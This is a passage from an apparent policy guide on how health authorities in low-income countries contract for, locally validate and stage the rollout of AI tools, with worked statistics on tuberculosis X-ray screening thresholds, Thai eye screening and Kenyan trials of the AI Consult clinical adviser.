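The donor appears so often because a host that pays nothing has no payment to withhold. If the donor pays the vendor directly, a slow or careless vendor loses no money by ignoring the clinics. The remedy is an agreement, signed by all three parties, that makes the vendor's next payment depend on the host confirming that the last period's terms were met. This is harder where the vendor is also the donor, as with gifts of software credits, and the host may then need another funder or its own ministry to hold the vendor to the terms. The Gates Foundation already sets conditions that protect people outside the grant, requiring organisations it funds to make the resulting products affordable and available in poorer countries.

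Lenders can help in a similar way. In May 2026 Kenya's State Department for Medical Services, the same department named in the insurance audit, sought open bids for a 40-user laboratory system with World Bank money. The department's tender, *Supply, delivery, installation & commissioning of NQCL's 40-User Laboratory Information Management System* (2026), includes general contract conditions that the purchaser can modify or add to. Bidders know those terms before they set a price, so the tender is a much better time to ask for data access than six years into a contract. Ghana used a similar World Bank tender for its National Data Exchange Hub.

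Joint purchasing works best for products that many countries use in the same form. The Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis supplies for national programmes, already offers X-ray-reading software in its catalogue. Twenty ministries that all ask for the same clause might get a large AI company to keep an old model available, which a single district can't do. Pooling can also start inside one country, where agencies that buy similar tools separately each get the terms of a small customer. *Nation's digital health drive faces major hurdles* (Ghanaian Times, 2026) reports that a November 2026 assessment of Ghana's digital health work found duplicated projects and poor coordination.

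Open-source tools remove some of the need to bargain. If anyone can download a model's files, the host can keep a version for as long as it likes, though it still needs staff and servers to run it.

A poor host can also offer the vendor reliable payment in return. A vendor that expects to wait 300 days for payment will add the cost of waiting to its price or cut corners on the work. If a donor puts six months of fees into a protected account that an investigation or a change of minister can't freeze, the vendor has a good reason to turn over administrator access and complete a proper handover. The same account would have covered Ghana's $64,510 bill.

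### What free credits hide

The claim that Kenya had spent nothing on its insurance system may be true of the first day, but it leaves out the ten years of fees. A gift of credits can mislead a host in the same way. Credits let the host use a vendor's service up to a stated value, usually until a stated date. The vendor normally calculates that value at its own list prices. The host can't spend the credits with another company and loses any left at the end.

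Suppose a vendor gives the example district $200,000 in credits for two years. The model costs $20,000 a year, so the district will use $40,000 of the credits and lose the other $160,000. If another company's model did the job equally well for a quarter of the price, the gift would save the district only $10,000. The offer could still be worth accepting, but it would contribute $10,000 to $40,000 to a project costing about $284,000 over the two years.

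To work out what an offer like this will cost, the host needs its own estimate of how much it will use, a quote from at least one competitor and the vendor's written price for the first year after the credits end. The model is such a small part of the district's cost that tripling its price would raise the annual total by only 28%. A donated licence for a complete application is riskier because the vendor can set any price at renewal, and by then the nurses know no other program and the records are in that program's format.

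The district should also budget for the tool at its full cash price from the first year, with the donor's contribution on a separate line. The finance office will then know in advance how much it will have to replace when the gift ends.

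## Testing the tool on local patients before use

If the agreement allows the host to test the tool, the host should do so before any patient depends on the results. Local validation means measuring a tool's accuracy with the patients, equipment and staff of the place where it will be used. The vendor will usually have accuracy figures, but even if they are honest, they come from other patients and equipment. Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis is the best case to learn from, because independent researchers have tried the same products in many countries and can check the results against a laboratory test of sputum, the phlegm people cough up.

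### Why accuracy changes from place to place

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Both depend on who the patients are. People who go to hospital with tuberculosis have often been ill for months, and the damage shows clearly on an X-ray. Someone with tuberculosis who is screened at a market may be at an early stage and feel well. WHO's toolkit for tuberculosis programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, also lists as factors HIV, which makes the signs of tuberculosis on an X-ray less obvious, and smoking, which changes how the lungs look.

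The share of flagged people who are ill depends on how common the disease is, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a tuberculosis test has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Among 1,000 coughing hospital patients, of whom 20% have tuberculosis, it flags 180 ill people and 240 healthy ones, so 43% of those flagged are ill. Among 1,000 people at a market, of whom 1% have tuberculosis, it flags 9 ill people and 297 healthy ones, so 3% of those flagged are ill. A nurse who learned at the hospital to take a positive result seriously would be wrong to react the same way at the market.

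*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that the X-ray machine also affected the accuracy of some products. Language and record-keeping can similarly affect tools that read text. Nurses use abbreviations, mix languages and leave out whatever they had no time to write, while developers often test their models on complete cases in good English.

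### From a score to a decision

Most of these products give each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, that is easy to mistake for a probability. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai. Among people with a valid sputum result, 24% of those who scored 0.9 or more had tuberculosis, compared with 3% of those who scored between 0.5 and 0.59.

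Anyone who scores above the programme's threshold gives sputum for a confirmatory test, usually on a GeneXpert machine, which detects the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people with tuberculosis but also sends more healthy people for testing.

WHO (2021) recommends that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, but the recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence WHO rated as low certainty. Because accuracy varied from place to place even with the same product at the same threshold, WHO considers a separate threshold essential for each product, setting and population. In June 2025 WHO approved six products for screening after FIND, a Geneva organisation that evaluates diagnostic tests, independently assessed them. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025)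 carries the announcement, which advises against using the software on children under 15 and calls for a confirmatory test before treatment. A ministry can use the list to choose which products to try, but it still has to find its own threshold.

Suppose a district screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have tuberculosis. This rate is realistic, as *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports 99 cases among 9,914 people in rural South Africa. The table compares two thresholds. The lower one gives 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, WHO's minimum for a test that sorts patients before laboratory testing.

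| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 85% |
| Ill people found | 90 | 80 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 2,970 | 1,485 |
| Confirmatory tests needed | 3,060 | 1,565 |
| Tests per case found | 34 | 20 |

The lower threshold looks better only if the laboratory has enough machines to run the extra tests. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* (Eneogu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes screening trucks in Nigeria whose two GeneXpert machines could together run 32 tests a day. If the district has one such machine, it can run 16 tests a day. Over 100 days of screening 100 people a day, that is 1,600 tests, just enough for the higher threshold.

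At the lower threshold, the laboratory would receive 3,060 samples. If it tested as many as it could in the order they arrived and threw away the rest, it would find about 47 cases, compared with 80 at the higher threshold. In practice, it would probably fall behind, and people would move away before their results came. With a second machine, the district could run 3,200 tests and find all 90 cases.

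Finding the ten extra cases would take 1,495 more tests, or about 150 per case. At about $10 a cartridge, the price the Nigerian programme paid, each case would cost around $1,500 to find. That may be worth paying, since people with untreated tuberculosis infect others. But the district might find more cases by using the same tests elsewhere. The Nigerian teams found an average of 2.4 cases per screening event in prisons and 1.5 in poor urban neighbourhoods, although the numbers varied widely between events.

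### What independent tests found in Africa and Asia

In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans, of whom 258 had tuberculosis. They installed the software on their own servers, so the makers never received the images and could not adjust their products to them. With the threshold set to detect about 90% of tuberculosis cases, the best product, from the Korean company Lunit, correctly ruled out the disease in 68% of the people without it. The three weakest products each did so in fewer than half.

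The thresholds varied even more than the accuracy. CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores X-rays from 0 to 100. In an earlier study in Bangladesh, version 7 reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50. In South Africa, the same version needed a threshold of 3 to reach that sensitivity, and a threshold of 50 would have found only 64% of cases. Part of the reason may be that the Bangladeshi study tested people who had come to screening centres, while 57% of the South Africans with tuberculosis reported no symptoms.

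Copying can harm many people. According to Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes*, a South African programme had screened more than 450,000 people from 33 mobile clinics by December 2024. If 1% of them had tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 64% instead of 90% would mean about 1,170 more missed cases.

Using the maker's suggested threshold is no safer. Some makers recommend the midpoint of the scale, but at that threshold, sensitivity in the South African results ranged from below 50% to 89%, depending on the product.

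Past tuberculosis causes the most trouble because it leaves scars that look like active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR cleared 87% of people without active tuberculosis who had never had the disease, but only 37% of those who had. Raising the threshold for people with past tuberculosis helps very little. When Qin and colleagues chose a separate threshold that kept 90% sensitivity in this group, specificity was 33%. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* also found lower accuracy after past tuberculosis, in clinics in Lesotho and South Africa. In a town with many tuberculosis survivors, the software is likely to send many people without active disease for laboratory tests.

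Age matters for a similar reason, since older people have had more time to develop scars. Eleven of the 12 products did worse in people aged 55 or over than in those under 35. The evidence on HIV is less clear. Most products were somewhat less accurate in people with HIV, but the differences could have been chance. Earlier evaluations of CAD4TB had found a significant drop in accuracy. Qin and colleagues suggest the software may have improved, but only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV, which is too few to settle the question.

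The Ugandan results were better than the figures in the worked example. At the maker's threshold of 0.5, sensitivity was 79% and specificity 95%. At 0.1, they were 90% and 84%. Among the district's 10,000 people, the lower threshold would find 90 cases with about 1,700 tests instead of 3,060, and one machine could nearly handle 1,700. A district that knew its software performed this well could leave the threshold low without buying a second machine, so testing the software locally might pay for itself.

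Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds for different ages and sexes. They set each threshold so that at least 2% of the people scoring just above it would have tuberculosis. The threshold was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. Overall sensitivity rose from 75% to 77% with no loss of specificity. A small programme could reasonably leave this for later, since staff who have to remember four thresholds will sometimes apply the wrong one.

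### How many people a test needs

The usual formula for the number of confirmed cases needed to estimate sensitivity, which Nancy Fenn Buderer set out in a 1996 paper on sample sizes, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) ÷ *d*²

Here *Se* is the sensitivity the testers expect, *d* is the margin of error they will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 cases.

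The testers don't know in advance who is ill, so they must divide the number of cases they need by the disease rate. At a rate of 1%, finding 138 cases means testing the sputum of some 13,800 people. At 2% it takes 6,900 people, and at 0.5% it takes 27,600. Some people cannot cough up a sample (15% of those asked in the Nigerian trial), so getting 13,800 samples would mean asking about 16,200 people. The study also grows as the expected sensitivity falls towards 50%, where the sample-size formula gives its highest value. At an expected sensitivity of 80%, the study needs 246 cases, or 24,600 people at a 1% disease rate.

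Cartridges for 13,800 tests would cost about $138,000, nearly as much as the example district would spend in a year on an LLM tool for all its clinics. One machine running 16 tests a day would take more than three years to run them. If the district accepted a margin of error of ten percentage points, it would need only 35 cases, or about 3,500 people, but it could not tell a tool that finds 80% of cases from one that finds nearly all of them. Each group the ministry wants to check separately, such as people with HIV, needs its own 138 cases.

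Specificity is easy to measure by comparison. If it is around 70%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes 323 people without the disease, and a screening programme sees that many in a few days.

A national tuberculosis programme could do the full study once for each kind of setting and share the thresholds with every district, so a single district should not attempt it. Thailand offers a partial model, since its health ministry's tuberculosis division submitted CAD4TB to the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2026) for assessment. The programme should keep the X-rays and laboratory results so that it can run the next version on them. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, warn that an update can change the threshold a programme needs.

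### Cheaper tests and their biases

A case–control study is a quicker way to test the software. The testers take stored X-rays from 138 people already known to have tuberculosis and a similar number known not to, run them through the software and finish within weeks. WHO's toolkit allows this design but warns that the sample may not resemble the people the programme will screen. Clinic records cover patients who felt ill enough to come. In the rural South African programme, 79% of the people with tuberculosis had no symptoms, and a radiologist had judged the X-rays of 19% to be normal. A test built on clinic records would include few such people, so it would make the software look more sensitive than it is.

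Reusing existing X-rays saves work but can bias the threshold, as a study in Lusaka shows. *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) reused 1,890 X-rays from an earlier search for cases. The set suits Lusaka well because it included 289 people with tuberculosis, twice the minimum, and 37% of the people had HIV. But 92% had at least one symptom, so the resulting threshold would be a sensible starting point for patients who come in coughing and probably too high for a team that screens everyone at a bus station.

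Another way to save cartridges is to test only people who score above some low value. The testers then have to guess how many of the rest have tuberculosis. In the Ugandan study, 83% of people scored below 0.1, and none of them gave sputum. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, a figure they supported with data from another Ugandan study. If the true share was 0.3%, the national average, sensitivity at the maker's threshold would be 66% instead of 79%, and specificity would hardly change.

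Researchers disagree about whether leaving untested people out of an evaluation makes specificity look too high or too low. Qin and colleagues left out people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, because the survey had not tested them, and believe this made both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Sung and colleagues argue that leaving out such people makes specificity look too low. They seem to be right, since most of the missing people are healthy and would get low scores. Both teams agree that any cases among the missing people affect sensitivity.

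The remedy is to test a random sample of low scorers, though one district's sample gives only a rough estimate. If a district tested 1,000 low scorers and found no cases, the true rate among them could still be as high as 0.3%. In a district of 10,000 people with 8,300 low scorers, the tool could therefore have missed up to 25 cases, a quarter of the total. Ten districts that pooled their samples could lower this upper limit to two or three cases each.

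A third shortcut is to use a radiologist's opinion in place of the laboratory test. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*, a review, advises against it because radiologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves on a second reading. A single laboratory test can also miss cases. In Nigeria, the programme followed up people who had scored 80 or more on CAD4TB but had a negative sputum result. Over the following months it found tuberculosis in 11 of them, about 6%. Some were probably already ill when screened, which would mean the laboratory test missed cases that the software had correctly flagged.

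Many programmes choose a threshold to fit their workload without considering sensitivity. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, lists four strategies for setting the threshold: "set and forget", adjusting it when problems appear, adjusting it in planned steps, and doing WHO's full study.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used old X-rays to choose a threshold for its tuberculosis screening software in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team began with 641 X-rays from the months before it had the software. Radiologists had sent 224 of those people, or 35%, for testing. The team scored the X-rays with the software and found that the 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have sent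 about the same number of people for testing. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the 87 people screened, also 35%. The team set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing people.

Two weeks later the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team moved the threshold to 28. That decision rested on 88 people, a group small enough for the true share to have been anywhere from 27% to 48%, but the following months bore it out. After eight months the team checked how many cases it was finding among people who scored just above the threshold. Of 473 who scored from 28 to 31, seven had tuberculosis. The team raised the threshold to 32, having calculated that this would have saved 402 tests and missed those seven cases out of 340. The maker's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340, or 26%. (The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, which covers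 only the cases lost in moving from 50 to 60.)

The 340 cases leave out anyone who scored below 28, so the team knows how many more cases each new threshold missed than 28 did, but not how many 28 itself missed. The method is still the most useful one for a district, because it needs only old X-rays, a laboratory count and a spreadsheet. It also reassured the radiologists and other staff, some of whom distrusted the software when it disagreed with them. During the project, MSF had the money to buy two more GeneXpert machines and hire technicians, which most districts will not have.

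A full study in the Nigerian programme would have meant testing about 30,000 people over six months, with $300,000 of cartridges. The team therefore tried a low threshold of 40, along with a question about long-lasting coughs, on 1,875 people over eight days. This referred 96 people a day for testing, but the machines could test 32. Only two people were found to have tuberculosis, at a cost of $3,842 in cartridges each.

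Nobody who scored between 40 and 59 had the disease, so the team raised the threshold to 60, which cut the share of people flagged from 41% to 14%. The decision was sensible for the laboratory, but the evidence for it is limited. About 500 people scored in that range, and finding no cases among them is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, or three cases in 500, which is more than the two cases the team found above the range.

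### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

A test on stored images doesn't show whether nurses can take good ones. Google learned this in Thailand, where nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to check for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The nurses used to send the photographs to an eye specialist and could wait weeks for an answer. Google's software, which had matched specialists in laboratory tests, gave a result in minutes.

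Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Most of the clinics had no room that could be darkened properly, so many eye photographs came out dim or blurred. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months, and under the study's rules, patients with rejected images were referred to a specialist at another site. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see nothing wrong with the eye, and some discouraged patients from joining the study because the journey would mean missing a day's work. Uploads took a minute or more on slow connections. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

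Rejecting bad photographs was a reasonable safety measure, because guessing from them would have been worse, but it changes what the accuracy figure means. Suppose software finds 90% of diseased eyes in readable photographs and 21% of patients have unreadable ones. The programme finds about 71% of the people with disease if none of those 21% see the specialist, and 92% if all of them do, though the specialist then has many more patients to examine. A local test should therefore count everyone who was photographed and record how many of the people referred actually went.

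Google and its Thai partners then ran a larger study at nine clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues report results for 7,651 patients, with specialists reviewing the software's findings. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91%, against 85% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. So the model had been able to screen patients accurately all along in clinics where staff could take usable photographs. The clinics referred almost a third of the patients, some because of unreadable images or poor eyesight, so even accurate software created a lot of work for the hospitals.

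In 2024 Google announced that it was licensing the model to companies in Thailand and India, which planned to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. In India the software had by then screened more than 600,000 people. Arthur Brant and colleagues (2025) checked about 4,500 of them and found a sensitivity of about 97% for the most serious stages of the disease. The early trouble in Thailand did not end the tool's use, so a host that finds similar trouble in a small test should ask what would fix it before rejecting the software.

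### Testing LLMs with local cases

An LLM's advice cannot be checked against a laboratory result, so a host needs a set of cases, clinicians who agree on what a good answer contains, and time to mark the replies.

Public question sets are an inexpensive first test. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) contains 15,000 questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries, covering 32 specialties. The 30 LLMs tested scored clearly lower on its multiple-choice questions than on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Models specialised for medicine did worse than general ones. Small models that could run on a local device struggled to pass, which matters to a host that wants to keep its own copy of a model or work without a connection. Those models are now two years old, so their ranking is out of date, but a ministry can put the same questions to whatever a vendor offers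 today. A high score could partly reflect memorisation, though, because the vendor may have trained its model on the public questions.

Consumers in *AfriMed-QA* generally preferred the LLMs' answers to clinicians'. A patient can judge whether an answer is clear and kind but usually not whether the dose is right, so these preferences are weak evidence of quality.

Cases from the clinics themselves are a better test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* tested five LLMs and local clinicians on about 500 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Physicians marked the replies without knowing who had written which, and the LLMs scored higher overall. In the Rwandan study by Rutunda and colleagues, which used community health workers' own questions, the LLMs that beat local clinicians in English did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda.

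The Rwandan result is encouraging about language, but it may not hold for every model or for smaller languages with less written text. LLMs graded answers in Kinyarwanda poorly, so the host needs clinicians who speak the language to mark the replies, even if using another LLM would be cheaper.

Because national guidelines differ, an answer can be right in one country and wrong in another. A London doctor would seldom test a child with fever for malaria, while a nurse in western Kenya should do so routinely. The recommended drugs differ too. Markers should therefore have the national guideline and a list of what the clinic stocks, and give lower marks to advice that a nurse could not follow.

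A tool can score well on following guidelines and still give harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an LLM tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. There, 99% of the tool's advice followed local guidelines, but 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation. Almost half of the harmful recommendations involved unsuitable medicines, which is hard to reconcile with the 99% figure, so the guideline scoring was probably too lenient. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, at least in part, in 59% of cases. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. If the example district had the same rates, its staff would act on harmful advice in about 23,000 visits a year.

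Sivanathan and colleagues argue that tests on well-written cases hide the main weakness of LLMs, which is answering without asking for missing information. In one experiment they describe, models identified the right condition in 94.9% of written cases. When 1,298 members of the public described the same problems to the models in their own words, the participants named the right condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without AI. In another, researchers simulated 1,000 conversations about headaches. When they cut the patient's history to a fifth, the models indicated that they couldn't yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, versus 5.2% with the full history.

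Atman Labs, the AI company that led this work, may have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary LLMs fall short. The first experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones are likely to ask better questions. The argument is also about patients who use a chatbot alone, whereas a nurse who types in her findings supplies much of the missing history. But some of her notes will be nearly empty, particularly at the end of a long queue, and a host can easily check how a model responds to such notes.

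For the example district, a reasonable first test would use 300 cases:

- 200 come from real visits, with names removed and the nurses' own wording, abbreviations and spelling left alone.
- 50 are copies of real cases with one important fact deleted, such as a pregnancy or a drug allergy. The model passes if it asks about the missing fact or warns that the answer depends on it.
- 50 are dangerous illnesses that look ordinary at first, because a random sample of visits will contain very few.

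Nurses should write or choose the test cases in the languages they and their patients use, and the district should not share the cases with the vendor. If two clinicians mark every reply at 20 minutes each, the work takes 200 hours and costs about $3,300 at the Rwandan price for a doctor's answer, a small fraction of the tool's yearly cost.

The results will be rough. If the markers find no dangerous answer among the 200 ordinary cases, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or 7,500 visits a year in this district. Measuring a harm rate near the Kenyan 7.8% to within two points would take about 690 ordinary cases. The 300 cases are enough to reject a poor tool, and the two markers should agree on what counts as poor before they start. They might reject any model that gives a dangerous dose to a pregnant woman or misses more than five of the 50 disguised illnesses. A vendor who objects to the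 marking can ask a third clinician to review the disputed replies.

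## Introducing the tool in stages and measuring its effect

A test on 300 stored cases can show how the tool answers, but not what a nurse does with the answer when 20 people are waiting. The host has to learn that in working clinics. If it introduces the tool in a few clinics at a time, a fault that the test missed will affect fewer patients.

### Four stages

The table sets out four stages for the example district. The limits are judgements, and a ministry may want to change them, but it should settle them before the tool arrives, as with the site check.

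| Stage | What happens | What to measure | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, four weeks | The tool runs on real visits in ten clinics, and staff don't see its output | Speed of replies, number of alerts, and dangerous advice in a sample of 400 replies | Over one reply in 20 takes more than 30 seconds, or more than eight of the 400 are dangerous |
| Supervised sites, eight weeks | Staff in four clinics use the tool, and a supervisor sits with them every week | Length of visits, serious alerts that staff ignore, dangerous advice that they follow | Visits take over two minutes longer, or reviewers trace a serious injury or death to the advice |
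| Controlled comparison, six months | Twenty clinics drawn by lot use the tool while the other twenty wait | One action that the tool should improve, plus hospital admissions and deaths | The action doesn't improve, or admissions or deaths rise without another explanation |
| Wider use | The waiting clinics start, five at a time | The same things, on a smaller sample | Clinics wait over a week for help, or reviewers fall a month behind |

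Silent running can't harm patients through bad advice, because nobody treating them sees the advice. But if a reviewer finds that the tool caught a dangerous illness the nurse missed, the reviewer must phone the clinic the same day.

At this stage, reviewers learn more from the cases where the tool and staff disagree than from how often they agree, provided a doctor or a laboratory test can show which was right. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a system for tracking fevers in four Ugandan districts that agreed closely with the judgements of Village Health Teams, the local community health workers. That is reassuring, but a tool that always agreed with them would add nothing, and when both are wrong, the mistake counts as agreement.

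In the controlled comparison, drawing lots to decide which clinics get the tool first stops officials from starting with the best-run ones. The Limpopo health department's randomised trial lost much of its value when hospitals received their computers out of turn, so the district should fix the order in writing and allow no swaps.

The evaluation should measure the action named in the original problem statement. Suppose 80% of children with fever get a malaria test and the district hopes the tool will raise that to 90%. The usual sample-size formula gives about 200 children in each group. Because staff at one clinic tend to treat children alike, the district should collect perhaps four times as many, or 40 from each clinic. A clerk could count them from the registers, and the district doesn't have to prove again that testing children with fever is worthwhile.

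### How AI Consult works

AI Consult, the LLM adviser in Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, went through similar stages in a different order. Penda released an early version in February 2024, rebuilt it, gave the new version to half its clinicians in January 2025 and then took part in a randomised trial.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Whenever the officer completes a section of the electronic record, such as the complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the system sends the text without the patient's name to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models now outperform. It also sends Penda's instructions, which include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good replies. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can click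 on or ignore. Red opens a box that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything.

Many faults appeared only when clinicians tried the tool. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the 2024 version and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically. In testing, acknowledging one red box could trigger another check and another red box. The tool also recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer. When many clinicians used it at once, replies slowed so much that advice came too late to be useful. Penda discovered the delays by watching clinicians at work in every clinic, and engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

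Some officers also wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, when it was too late to change the prescription, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit. A district would find similar problems at its supervised sites. To fix them, it would need a vendor willing to keep changing the software and managers with time to coach.

### Two reviews of the 2024 version

Soon after the first release, Penda's quality team scored the tool's replies in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Sixty-four replies scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and one case had too few notes to judge. The team found nothing unsafe, which helped persuade Penda to develop the tool further.

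In a later review by Agweyu and colleagues, a panel of physicians checked 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found the 7.8% rate of harmful advice mentioned earlier. Penda's audit found no harmful advice in 99 cases, which would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of happening at that rate. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but it seems more likely that the panel applied a stricter standard than the team that ran the tool. A host should therefore have people from outside the project judge the replies at every stage.

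Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the officers' final notes. In 118 visits, the tool also led the officer to remove a risk that had been in her first notes. These counts alone can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harms, since a prevented overdose matters far more than an unnecessary blood test. Officers ignored most of the tool's advice, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, but still accepted more than half of the harmful recommendations. Agweyu and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric and want better safeguards because of it.

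### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly assigned about half the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics to receive the rebuilt tool. The study covers 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. The widely reported falls of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors come from these ratings.

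In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that officers without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Either primary care at a well-run clinic is worse than most people suppose, the raters marked strictly, or both are true.

OpenAI paid for the study. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and ten worked for Penda, which had developed the tool with its records supplier. OpenAI also chose the physicians who rated the visits, 29 of whom were from Kenya. The raters didn't know which visits had used the tool, so they couldn't deliberately favour it, and a harsh or lenient rater would have affected both groups. But they saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes will make a visit look better even if the patient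 gets the same care.

The measured benefit was larger when LLMs graded the study visits than when physicians did. In the grading by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, treatment errors fell by 22%. A host that saves money by using an LLM to grade its pilot may well overestimate the tool's benefit.

Penda ran the tool silently for the officers who didn't have it, recording the alerts they would have seen. It could then compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month the rate was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts. After Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues', the rate fell substantially.

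This measure is cheap and any host could copy it, but it counts an officer's correct rejection of a bad alert as a failure. Managers who push staff to lower the figure should also check a sample of the alerts that staff followed.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose officers didn't. This difference could easily be chance, and only 38.5% of patients answered.

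### The randomised trial

The trial that followed was more independent, though two of its authors hold stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation funded it, and Agweyu and colleagues say that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

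Research assistants, who didn't know which group a patient was in, made follow-up calls 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six family physicians judged each case.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The main result, however, was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were lower with the tool after adjustment. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, which are slightly worse with the tool, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair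 of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives only a 23% fall in failures. Both news accounts add that the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted results can both be correct because the researchers randomised officers, not patients. By chance, the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 trial patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while those without it saw 401 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group that sees more of them can have more failures even if the tool helps. The table shows this with two invented clinics of roughly those sizes.

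| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) | 20 in 400 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 in 100 (1%) | 9 in 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 41 in 1,100 (3.7%) | 29 in 1,000 (2.9%) |

The tool does better in each clinic and worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where more people fail. The trial's adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and allows for differences between officers. The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic and two per officer.

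The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the odds of failure could be anywhere from 45% lower with the tool to 8% higher. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model pulls each small clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. The evidence suggests a small benefit but does not establish one. The 2025 study divided the officers evenly within each clinic, and a district that randomises staff should do the same.

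### Why better notes did not mean healthier patients

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 trial visits. Officers with the tool again did better, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating on each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may hardly change their outcomes. Without the tool, 98% of patients in the trial avoided treatment failure, which left few failures to prevent.

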